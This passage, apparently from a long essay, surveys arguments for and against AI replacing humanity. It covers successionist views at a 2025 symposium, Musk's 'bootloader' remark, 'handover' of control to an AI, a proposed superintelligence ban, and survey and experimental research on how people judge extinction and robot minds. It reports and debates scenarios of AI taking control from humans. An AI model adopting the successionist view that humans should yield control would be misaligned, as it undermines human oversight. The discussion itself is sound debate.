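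Rubin therefore defends attachment to humanity by appealing to what humans already value. He thinks that love, courage and charity are inseparable from being mortal, and that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to commit suicide. He spends more of the essay on the danger than on this defense.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, mainly feared that people would die. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000, he worried that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. He quoted Moravec's account of how northern mammals displaced nearly all of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the Americas. Joy urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called "relinquishment", and proposed inspections like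 those governments use for weapons.

Joy also doubted that robots would be humanity's children in any real sense, or that people who moved into machines would still be human. When he asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about people merging with machines, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, as the Erewhonian's opponents had also said.

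Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would go to war over whether to build "artilects", machines so far beyond humans that he called them gods. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to prevent it, and a third group would hope to become artilects by adding machinery to their own bodies. The Terrans would fear that artilects might exterminate humanity with no more thought than a person gives to killing a mosquito, so they would attack the Cosmists before they could build artilects. De Garis expected the war to be fought with late twenty-first-century weapons and to kill billions.

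De Garis sided with the Cosmists, although his forecast frightened him. He predicted that, as in *Erewhon*, humans would die fighting one another over machines that had not yet harmed anyone.

Fear of being killed dominates in Čapek, Joy and de Garis, and it is prominent in Rubin. Bernal is the exception, since the future he preferred for ordinary people was safe. The prominence of this fear is unsurprising in a century of mechanised war and nuclear weapons, but it means that the best-known warnings of the period were not objections to replacement as such. A guarantee of safety would have answered a large part of them.

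### The "Worthy Successor" symposium

In September 2025, ten years after Page's private exchange with Musk, people who shared Page's view met at the New York Academy of Sciences. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, had organised an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far above humans that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

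Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then control the evolution of both. The biologist expected only a select group of people to make it through. Bernal's forecast was similar, except that the people left behind kept the Earth. A researcher at a large AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on.

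Successionists want humanity to make way for something more valuable. Samuel's main reply is to ask to whom it would be more valuable. In her view, value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. This reply expresses attachment to humanity, and it would apply to a gentle successor as well as a violent one. Whether it is a good argument depends on whether impartial value exists, which successionists assume and Samuel denies.

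Her attachment to humanity leaves room for a good deal of change. She points out that humans have always changed, and that even farming altered the shape of their jaws. She quotes Pope Leo's encyclical as an example of the usual "pro-human" position, which she faults for relying on fixed traits and giving too little guidance about which changes to accept.

Some AI researchers attribute objections like hers to a "mind virus" that makes people favour humans over AI, according to Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Lanier thinks only a few people believe this, though some of them are in very influential positions. The "mind virus" is a ruder version of the claim that rejection is a reflex, since both attribute the belief to something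 other than good reasons.

Landymore has a fair objection to the successionists. They call humans expendable, yet give them a special role in the cosmos as the stepping stone to something greater. It is not obvious why humanity should have a cosmic mission if nothing about it is special.

### Musk's bootloader

Ginevra Davis embraces that mission in *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena. She proposes that building superintelligence may be the meaning of human life, writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She considers a difficulty taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If people learned that aliens had bred them for food, they would know their purpose but would hardly call it the meaning of life. Davis thinks that building superintelligence is a better purpose than being food, because greater minds might discover whatever meaning the universe has.

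Davis compares humanity with the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island and gave up their old cultures for their children's sake. The comparison is strained, because those immigrants had good reason to expect that their children would care about them, whereas Davis allows that superintelligent AIs might destroy human projects, and probably humans, the way builders raze an ant colony.

Davis took her theme from Musk, whose attitude to the idea has changed. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that unfortunately this was increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without expressing hope or regret. In his post of October 2026, he called the same outcome a success. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he had recast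 his old warning while keeping his concerns about AI safety.

Many people read Musk's October post as support for replacing humans. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) includes reactions to it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species.

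Musk's bootloader comparison implies that humans will lose control and standing, but he did not mention extinction. As Davis explains, a bootloader stops running once it has started the main system, but it is not necessarily deleted. The comparison therefore leaves open whether anyone will die. It fits what Musk told The Economist in July. According to Teslarati, he said humans had about ten years before they lose meaningful control.

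Musk's forecast hardly changed in those twelve years, but his attitude to it did. If his aversion in 2014 was a reflex, it was one that time or argument could weaken. But he is one person with a large financial interest in AI, so his change of attitude is weak evidence about anyone else.

### What the word "successionism" leaves out

Torres thinks the attention to successionists has made the debate misleading. The term "successionist" implies that only people who would hand the world to autonomous AIs want humanity to be replaced, which obscures the larger group in Silicon Valley who hope to become the posthumans themselves.

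Torres gives Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an example. Altman does not appear to be a successionist, but he has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain if he dies first. Another example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits.

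Torres cites Samuel's article as giving the wrong impression. This is a little unfair, because Samuel reports that some guests were transhumanists, who want to improve the species with technology, and that not everyone at the symposium accepted the successionist label. But the general point is sound. Someone attached to humanity as such can't ignore Bernal's altered humans just because they started out as people.

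Torres goes further and calls the larger group "pro-extinctionist". Some of its members hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that posthumans and ordinary humans can share the future. Torres considers this totally implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans. Bernal had the same worry in 1929, and it is reasonable. Yet Torres also says that Amodei would probably never publicly say that the species should die out. Calling him a pro-extinctionist implies that he wants an outcome that Torres predicts but that he may not expect. It would be more accurate to say that he supports changes that would end in extinction if Torres is right.

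### Handover and the proposed ban

In November 2026, after three weeks in San Francisco, Ruxandra Teslo wrote that she had heard some residents say they could accept the end of humanity if something better followed. She does not think this opinion is common, and she has little to say to those who hold it. She is more worried about people who want humanity to survive but favour what they call "handover", in which an AI keeps humans comfortable and decides where civilisation goes.

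Teslo's main example is Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were good. She doubts that anyone could ever establish this. She also asks what democracy would mean under a ruler that most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to, and how people would remain useful to one another.

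Those are objections to loss of control and, to a lesser extent, loss of standing. Teslo mentions attachment, and wonders whether the wish to preserve humanity is "atavistic", but she doesn't defend it. She assumes her readers have it and argues about what they would be giving up. The Erewhonian's opponents were content with a future of handover, and she gives better reasons against it than he did.

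Her question about consent is also a practical one. Torres argues that supporters of handover have not thought about how it would happen when nearly everyone on Earth opposes it, and suggests that it might lead to conflict. De Garis predicted a similar conflict, but he expected people to fight because they feared extermination. In Torres's scenario, they might fight over a promised utopia they never asked for. Torres presents this as a hypothesis and does not support any resistance beyond debate and persuasion.

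So far the main resistance has been political. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and wants the next Congress to make that ban a priority.

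Bans like these suit people who fear death or loss of control, but they do less for people whose concern is attachment. A ban on certain kinds of AI would not by itself stop people from turning themselves into something else, as Bernal expected them to. The bill also faces a practical problem that Butler foresaw. To stop a dangerous machine before it exists, people have to decide which of today's harmless machines would lead to it. The Erewhonians eventually ruled that the mangle was dangerous, and their ban reached back 271 years, just far enough to include it.

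## What people say about human extinction and human priority

If humans reject replacement by reflex, nearly everyone should say that human extinction would be bad, and how it happens or what the world loses should matter little to them. They should also put humans ahead of other minds, however good those minds are. Psychologists have tested both predictions, mostly on Americans paid to answer online surveys. They found that opinions about extinction vary considerably and change easily. The preference for humans is harder to change, at least in adults, but a large minority don't share it.

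### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and about 78% said it would be. On average, participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Those who expected a better future for humanity tended to rate extinction as worse. This suggests they were thinking about what the world would lose, although a gloomy temperament could also lead people both to expect a worse future and to rate extinction as less bad.

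*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys that asked whether human extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. The respondents were 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. About two-thirds of each American sample and 70% of the Chinese sample said it would be bad. Between 7% and 9% of each sample said it would be good, and 21% to 27% said neither.

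About a third of the people in each sample did not call human extinction bad. This is easy to say on a web form, and some of them might feel differently if extinction were imminent. The samples are also small, and 143 online volunteers can't represent China's population. Still, not everyone rejects the end of humanity, at least in what they say.

Most people Coleman and colleagues asked pictured extinction as a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused great suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for calling extinction bad were that it would destroy all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that the victims would feel pain. Participants thought painless extinction was less bad than painful extinction, but still bad on average.

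A peaceful successor would weaken some of these reasons. Nobody would have to suffer, and a successor that inherited human science and art might carry human progress further. The duty to future generations is harder to assess because it depends on whether people would count machines as a future generation. The participants were imagining extinction with no successor, so their answers can't show how they would feel about being replaced by one.

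### Extinction compared with other priorities

When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In a later survey, Americans ranked it against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, in that order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

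Many people must have ranked extinction near the top of the eight issues and many others near the bottom, because its ranks varied more than they would have if everyone had ranked the issues at random (a standard deviation of 2.7, against 2.3).

People ranked human extinction low even though they thought it was possible. In the 2022 survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but wanted it to reach 30% before extinction became the top priority. The medians for Chinese participants were 15% and 40%. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. Those people then set a lower threshold for human extinction, a median of 9.5% instead of 20%, but they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare or education.

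A short course in expected value (the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is) did not change people's priorities either. People tended to put hospitals first, and Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed.

Concern about AI shows a similar pattern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a person can dread extinction and still think that nothing they vote for will prevent it. Still, whatever aversion these voters feel does not outweigh their ordinary political concerns.

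### Parfit's three outcomes

People who agree that extinction is bad may disagree about why. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that helps separate the reasons. He considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each outcome is obviously worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which gap is larger, the one between peace and 99% dead, or the one between 99% dead and 100% dead.

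He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people, because that gap accounts for nearly all of the deaths. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because killing everyone would also prevent survivors from rebuilding and having descendants, who might live on Earth for far longer than civilization has lasted so far.

Schubert and colleagues turned this into an experiment. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and they did not say what kind of catastrophe it was. They also lowered 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Suppose that killing everyone now alive has badness *D*, that each death counts equally, and that losing humanity's future has a further badness *F*. Going from no catastrophe to 80% dead then costs 0.8*D*, and going from 80% to 100% costs 0.2*D*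 + *F*. The final step is the worse one if *F* is greater than 0.6*D*. (With Parfit's 99%, *F* would have to be greater than 0.98*D*, so the change made it easier to agree with him.)

The researchers say that people find extinction "uniquely bad" if they think that the final step is worse. They divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. One group read the plain version. Another read about catastrophes that kill zebras, and another about catastrophes that leave people unable to have children but kill nobody. A fourth group read the plain version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

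Only people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order went on to compare the gaps. They made up between 78% and 92% of each group. These are the shares of them who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. But a reminder only a few sentences long doubled the share who agreed with his own view, which suggests that their opinions weren't firm. Schubert describes the judgement as not particularly stable in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Practical Ethics blog post about the experiments.

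The researchers explain the changes by what people attend to. In the plain version, people think about the victims, so *D* dominates. They feel less for individual zebras, and sterilised people stay alive, so in those versions *D* shrinks and the loss of the species stands out. The reminder and the utopia both draw attention to *F*. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the sterilisation part is weaker than the rest because the ten-percentage-point difference among Americans was not statistically significant. The utopia version also added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from the prospect of a happy future.

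Two further groups gave different answers. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, compared with 77% in the version with the utopia. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups devoted to reducing existential risk. The final sample was 71 people who considered reducing that risk the most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad, even without any mention of the utopia.

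These results are evidence against one version of the reflex claim, that people automatically recoil from the loss of the species. In the plain version, which didn't explain why extinction might be uniquely bad, people mostly reacted to the number of deaths. An automatic recoil should have led them to find extinction uniquely bad even without the explanation. People who did better on a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Special concern for humanity's survival therefore seems to come more from reflection than from an automatic reaction.

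A defender of the reflex claim could fairly reply that the reflex concerns rivals, and these experiments include none. This also limits what we can learn from the sterilisation version about peaceful replacement. Nobody dies early in either case, but in the sterilisation version nobody comes afterwards, and the people affected did not choose to be childless.

### A longer, thinner human future

Parfit's loss of the future could mean the loss of many happy lives or the end of humanity as something people want to continue. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate these two losses. They asked people to compare a future in which one million people are alive at a time for 300,000 years with one in which a billion are alive at a time for 300 years. Both futures contain 300 billion years of human life, with the same total number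 of people and the same level of happiness. People preferred the longer future, even though fewer people would be alive at any one time.

The finding comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample size or percentages, so it deserves less weight than the published experiments. Participants may also have had trouble setting aside practical worries. A world that ends in 300 years sounds like one where something goes badly wrong, and a million people sounds less crowded than a billion. But if the result holds up, many people value humanity's continuation in addition to the welfare of the humans in it. A happy successor could not fully satisfy that preference unless people saw it as a continuation of humanity.

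Some evidence suggests that people also value additional happy lives. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, 2022) found that participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. The Americans in Schubert's first survey were lukewarm about this, averaging only slightly above the midpoint. If people extended the same view to non-human minds, they might think that a happy successor made up for part of the loss from human extinction. However, Caviola's participants were asked about creating people, not machines.

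### Humans against cleverer chimpanzees

Experiments on human priority do give humans a rival, though only one individual at a time. *Humans First*, by Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, reports six of them. The researchers recruited 2,217 Americans and kept 1,919 after removing those who failed checks or did not finish.

Participants in the first experiment read about two individuals who had caught a deadly disease, with medicine for only one. Some of the pairs were a mentally impaired human and a chimpanzee. Participants also read that the two could have exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the humans and chimpanzees could suffer equally. When both had the higher of two levels of ability, 78% would save the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66% still chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee.

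In the next experiment, participants imagined technology that raised some chimpanzees to the mental level of a normal human or beyond. When the chimpanzee and the human had equal minds, 70% favoured saving the human. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, 53% favoured the human (not statistically distinguishable from half), 29% favoured the chimpanzee, and the rest thought it equally right to save either.

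Species matters a great deal to people, and mental capacity also matters. Most participants still favored the human when the chimpanzee became cleverer, but a substantial number no longer did.

Forty-one people in the first experiment rated the chimpanzee's mind below the human's even though they had just read that the two were equal. The researchers excluded them because they wanted to see what people choose once they accept the equality. Some may have read carelessly, but others may have rated the chimpanzee lower because it was a chimpanzee, and they would be the clearest examples of the reflex in any of these studies. People who treat an AI successor the same way would keep doubting its mind whatever they were told.

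The third experiment introduced aliens called Atlans. Some participants read that typical Atlans are as intelligent as humans, and others that they are about as intelligent as monkeys. Both versions included a few exceptions, so the researchers could vary an individual's intelligence separately from its species' norm. Averaged across the choices, 55% of participants favoured humans over members of the more intelligent species and 60% favoured them over members of the less intelligent one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people do not seem to decide on the basis of a species' typical capacities, although the reply to Singer that these capacities are what count may still be good philosophy.

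People favoured a human over a monkey much more often than over an alien, with 85% favouring the human over the monkey. Caviola and colleagues suspect a specific bias against animals, though they treat this finding as tentative. Such a bias would mean that the chimpanzee results probably overstate how strongly people would favour a human over a mind that was neither human nor animal. However, people might also have a specific prejudice against AIs.

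In the last experiment, 63% of participants favoured a human over an Atlan when they could help only one, but only 35% would actively harm an Atlan to help a human.

### The view that each species should favour its own

People might favour humans for two reasons. They might think that everyone ought to favour their own kind, which Caviola and colleagues call species-relativism. Or they might hold what the researchers call species-absolutism, the view that humans are worth more, so even an alien ought to save a human before another alien. A human choosing between a human and a chimpanzee would favour the human on either view, so to tell the views apart, the researchers varied who made the choice.

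In one experiment, participants considered a scenario in which humans and chimpanzees of equal ability were trapped in a research facility and a single rescuer could bring food to only one group. When participants had to choose a group, 79% said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. On a scale that let them rate both choices as equally right, the average answer for the chimpanzee rescuer was close to the middle.

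Another experiment used Atlans and a second alien species, the Bredlans, both as intelligent as humans. When a human had to choose between saving another human and saving an Atlan, 56% of participants thought the human should save the other human, and 43% thought the human should toss a coin. When an Atlan had to make the same choice, 40% thought it should save the Atlan, 46% thought it should toss a coin, and 14% thought it should save the human.

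The remaining choices show that the preference depends largely on kinship. When a human had to choose between an Atlan and a Bredlan, 95% of participants wanted a coin toss. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, 72% wanted a coin toss and 18% thought the Atlan should save the human. If participants had believed that humans were worth more, more of them would have wanted the Atlan to save the human.

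Many people are species-relativists, some lean towards absolutism, and a large group treats equally intelligent minds equally. The researchers expected religious people to be more absolutist, since some religions give humans a special place in creation, but found no link.

Page's insult only partly fits the relativists. They favour humans because of their species, but they do not rank other minds lower, and they would let an Atlan favour Atlans. Whether that excuses the preference is a separate question. Their view also implies that a successor ought to favour its own kind over humans, which is awkward for anyone hoping to live alongside one.

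### Children and the monkey who is smarter than everyone

An inborn preference should appear early in life. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) compared adults with children aged 6 to 10, testing 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain. Participants heard a story about a magical snowfall that long ago made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so. They then saw pairs of sinking boats and chose which one to save, or said they could not decide.

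The researchers scored each choice from −1 for saving the person to +1 for saving the monkey. When the person and the monkey were equal in intelligence and capacity for pain, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. The Spanish figures were almost the same, at −0.60 for adults and −0.18 for children. In both countries, children favoured the person much less than adults did.

Of the rivals to humans in these studies, a monkey smarter than any person comes closest to a superior successor. Adults leaned only slightly towards saving a clever person over the monkey, with averages of −0.20 in the United States and −0.09 in Spain. Children leaned towards saving the monkey, with averages of 0.41 and 0.45.

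This agrees with earlier research on how people value animals. Most children between 5 and 9 would save ten dogs over one human, whereas most adults would save one human over even a hundred dogs. This age difference gives some support to Freud's guess that people come to feel set apart from animals only as they grow up.

The 2025 study has limits. It compared people of different ages at one time and did not follow anyone as they grew up. The children may have found monkeys in boats appealing for reasons unrelated to morality. The researchers tested the choice between one person and five monkeys only in Spain, and on that choice the difference between children and adults was not significant. Both countries are Western, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

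Even with those doubts, the results are hard to reconcile with a strong preference for humans that is fixed from early childhood. An inborn tendency could still strengthen with age, as many do, and the Spanish children did slightly favour the person when the minds were equal. But children also have plenty of time between the ages of 6 and 18 to learn such a preference from their culture.

### Surveys that come close to asking about replacement

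None of these studies measured what people think of a successor replacing humanity. In the extinction surveys, nothing replaces humanity, and in the rescue experiments, humanity survives. Someone could save a human before an Atlan and still think that a galaxy full of Atlans would be a fine future, while someone with no preference about which to save could be appalled by the idea of Atlans taking over the Earth.

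Surveys that directly ask whether people would object to AI replacing humans are hard to find. Recent polls about AI mostly measure what people expect or fear. In March 2026, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of registered American voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very or not at all concerned. That question is about disempowerment, and voters may be unconcerned either because they think AI will never take control or because they would not mind if it did.

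An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026 has a similar problem. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. These are estimates of danger, so a successionist could give the same answers as Musk did in 2014.

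In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked readers who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and which of twelve futures from *Life 3.0* they preferred. In one, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people see the AIs as worthy descendants. The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents, who chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI and so don't represent the public. A person's favourite future also doesn't show whether they think the others would be bad, since they might rank graceful replacement second.

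A better test would adapt the experiment by Schubert and colleagues. Everyone would read that the last humans die peacefully after long lives, and the researchers would vary only what follows. One group would read that nothing follows, another that unconscious machines do, and a third that the successors are conscious, happy and fond of human music. If people reject replacement by reflex, whatever the successor is like, all three groups should rate the outcome about equally bad. That seems unlikely, because in existing studies people changed their answers when researchers altered the quality of humanity's future or the intelligence of a chimpanzee. Some participants would probably still object to the conscious, happy successors, and the most important result for the debate would be how many did.

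## Psychological explanations of the reaction

Psychologists have studied several reactions that might explain why people would object even to a harmless successor, but mostly on a much smaller scale, such as French Canadians' worries about English Canada or responses to a robot working in a pharmacy. Extending their findings to the replacement of humanity takes some guesswork. The explanations are still worth comparing because they make different predictions about which successors people would mind most.

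### Fear for the group's future

Collective angst is worry about whether one's group has a future. Michael Wohl, Nyla Branscombe and Stephen Reysen reported four studies of it in 2010. People felt more of it when their group faced the threat of physical or symbolic extinction than when it faced no threat. The more collective angst French Canadians felt about English Canada, the more they wanted to strengthen their own group. Reminding Jewish participants of the Holocaust had a similar effect.

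A group can also end while its members live on, if it loses what made it distinct. In *One day we might be no more*, Wohl, Giguère and colleagues (2011) studied people whose group might face such a loss. How much they wanted to protect the group depended on both that prospect and how strongly they identified with the group. The three studies were small, with 42, 60 and 94 participants, but they are the closest psychologists have come to studying transformation.

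Collective angst seems to depend more on how people assess a threat than on reflex. According to *Will We Be Harmed, Will It Be Severe, Can We Protect Ourselves?*, Québécois felt it when they judged that a threat was likely to harm their group, that the harm would be severe, and that the group could not protect itself. People who have this angst about AI should therefore feel less of it if persuaded that a successor is unlikely or harmless. But it is unclear what would count as harmless. A kind successor might hurt no individual human and still end humanity, and its kindness would not reassure people who consider that the worst harm.

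People can feel the same worry when their group may lose its leading position. In three experiments (with 77, 302 and 555 participants), Stefaniak and Wohl reminded white people in Canada, the United States and Britain that their share of the population was shrinking (*In time, we will simply disappear*). Among those who thought one race's gain must be another's loss, the reminder increased collective angst and reduced support for marginalized groups. If people react the same way to being replaced by AIs, the strongest objections should come from those who think any gain for AIs is a loss for humans.

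However, humanity may not be a group in the same sense as French Canadians, who can contrast themselves with English Canadians. Humanity has had no rival for thousands of years, so many people may seldom think of themselves as members of it. That would help explain why Americans ranked preventing human extinction only sixth among eight priorities.

### Wanting humans to stay distinct

People generally like their own group to differ from others, and they become uneasy when another group gets too similar. *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) tested whether this applies to robots. Each of 182 Italian participants saw photographs of one of three kinds of robot: plainly mechanical robots, humanoids with visible machinery, or androids designed to look exactly like people. They then rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including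 that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence and that it would soon control humans.

Agreement averaged 2.2 for the mechanical robots, 2.6 for the humanoids and 3.2 for the androids. The difference depended on how human the robots looked, not on how much of a mind people thought the robots had. In a second study, 51 psychology students rated all three kinds, and their ratings followed the same order. They also thought androids blurred the line between humans and machines the most (4.5, against 1.7 for the mechanical robots).

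Ferrari and colleagues conclude that people fear androids because androids blur the line between humans and machines. This may be right, but the students rated both the blurring and their fear in one sitting, so a general dislike of androids could have raised both ratings. The four statements used to measure fear also mix worries about human identity with worries about control and misuse. The fear was mild, since the average response in the larger study was on the disagree side of the neutral point, 4, even for androids.

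If people want humans to stay distinct, they should find a humanlike successor harder to accept than a strange one. That would be a problem for successionists, who often recommend AIs on the grounds that they will resemble us. Moravec, for example, described future machines as "mind children" built "in our image and likeness".

People can also preserve a distinction between humans and AI by changing which traits they consider essential to being human. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found a mild form of this and named it the AI Effect. In their experiment, described in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of twenty traits is to being human. Ten were traits that humans share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as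 humour, morality and love. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential.

These readers put more weight on the traits machines lacked. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the shared traits, such as logic and language, as less essential, but the readers did not. The experiment therefore only half supports the complaint that people retreat to a new account of human uniqueness whenever a machine catches up.

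The two psychologists collected their data before ChatGPT made language models famous. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they wonder whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop reacting this way. If the effect lasts, people will probably keep finding some important human quality that successor intelligences lack. But the participants rated what makes someone human, and a person can think that love is essential to being human without objecting to humans being replaced.

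*AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which AI agents with social and emotional skills made participants see real employees as less human, which led to their mistreatment. This happened less when the agents had abilities that humans can't have. A humanlike successor might therefore weaken people's attachment to humanity instead of leading them to defend it.

### Bias against robots as robots

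People might object to an AI successor simply because it is not a living thing. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, tried to isolate this bias by describing imaginary robots that look and talk exactly like people. In one of six experiments, participants saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy. Some read that she was human, and others that she was an advanced robot. Asked how comfortable they would feel shopping there, on a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave an average of 9.1 for the human and 5.4 for the robot. They also rated how much she seemed to have consciousness and a soul, giving the human 8.6 and the robot 1.7.

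A third group saw a real robot that looked almost human, and their comfort averaged only 3.9. So people were more comfortable with a perfect copy of a human than with an imperfect one. If they simply wanted to stay distinct, the perfect copy should have made them less comfortable. The androids in the Italian photographs were also real machines, and most likely imperfect copies. Some of the unease that Ferrari and colleagues measured may therefore come from the eeriness of imperfect copies, which better engineering could remove.

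De Freitas and colleagues call the preference for the human a kind of speciesism. But doubting that a robot is conscious is not necessarily prejudice. Participants in these experiments learned how the robot looked and what it could do, and many philosophers deny that behaviour alone can show whether something feels.

Better evidence of bias comes from an experiment in which the robots' job changed people's opinion of their minds. All 519 participants read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group also read that people sent these robots into radioactive mines, where the damage killed them early. On a scale from 0 to 100, this group rated the robots' capacity to understand harm at 40 and their own moral concern for the robots at 35, against 47 and 51 in a group that read nothing about mines. A dangerous job is no reason to think a robot has less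 of a mind. The researchers attribute the change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. People who feel bad about using something can feel better by deciding that it doesn't understand much.

The bias can also shift in robots' favour. In another experiment, 200 people watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Afterwards, belief that robots could have such minds averaged 6.4 out of 10 in the first group and 3.0 in the second. People in the first group were also more comfortable with robots in shops and restaurants, even though they saw robots as blurring the line between humans and machines more than the second group did. Everyone watched one of the two videos, so it is unclear whether the first made people friendlier to robots or the second made them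 less friendly.

Not everyone has the bias. About a third of the 610 people in one experiment scored low on a questionnaire about the moral standing of robots, and they rated a shop with a robot assistant about as highly as one with a human assistant.

If this bias is the main cause, people should accept an alien successor more readily than a machine with an equally good mind, and they should object less to the machine once they believe it is conscious. But people may also be wary of what an AI could do. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants, that described an AI as able to govern itself, able to feel, both or neither. Describing it as self-governing did more to make people see AI as a threat, while describing it as able to feel did more to make them think AIs deserve moral consideration.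 Every version described an AI, so a bias against AIs as such can't explain the difference, but a fear of losing control can. A successor's rich inner life would do little to relieve that fear.

### Preference for the existing state of affairs

People often favour an option because it is already in place. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this tendency status quo bias in 1988. In one of their experiments, participants imagined inheriting a large sum and chose how to invest it. More of them chose a given investment when they read that much of the money was already in it.

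Humans already have the leading place, so people with a status quo bias would want to keep it that way, whatever the successor is like. Of all the explanations, this one comes closest to the claim that people reject replacement by reflex. It also implies that people who grew up in a world that gentle machines had run for a thousand years would object just as much to handing it over to humans. Psychologists could test this by describing such a world to participants and asking whether humans should take charge of it.

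Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check, the reversal test, in 2006. Under this test, someone who thinks that any increase or decrease in something would be bad should explain why the present amount happens to be best. The test works better for things that come in degrees, such as intelligence, than for the question of who should be in charge.

The evidence that status quo bias affects attitudes to replacement is thin. De Freitas and colleagues could not completely rule out that participants preferred humans because they were used to them. They thought it unlikely, since participants found a perfect robot as easy to imagine as a person. They also doubted that fear of replacement explained their results, since people preferred the perfect robots to the cruder ones. (A perfect robot would presumably be better at taking someone's job.)

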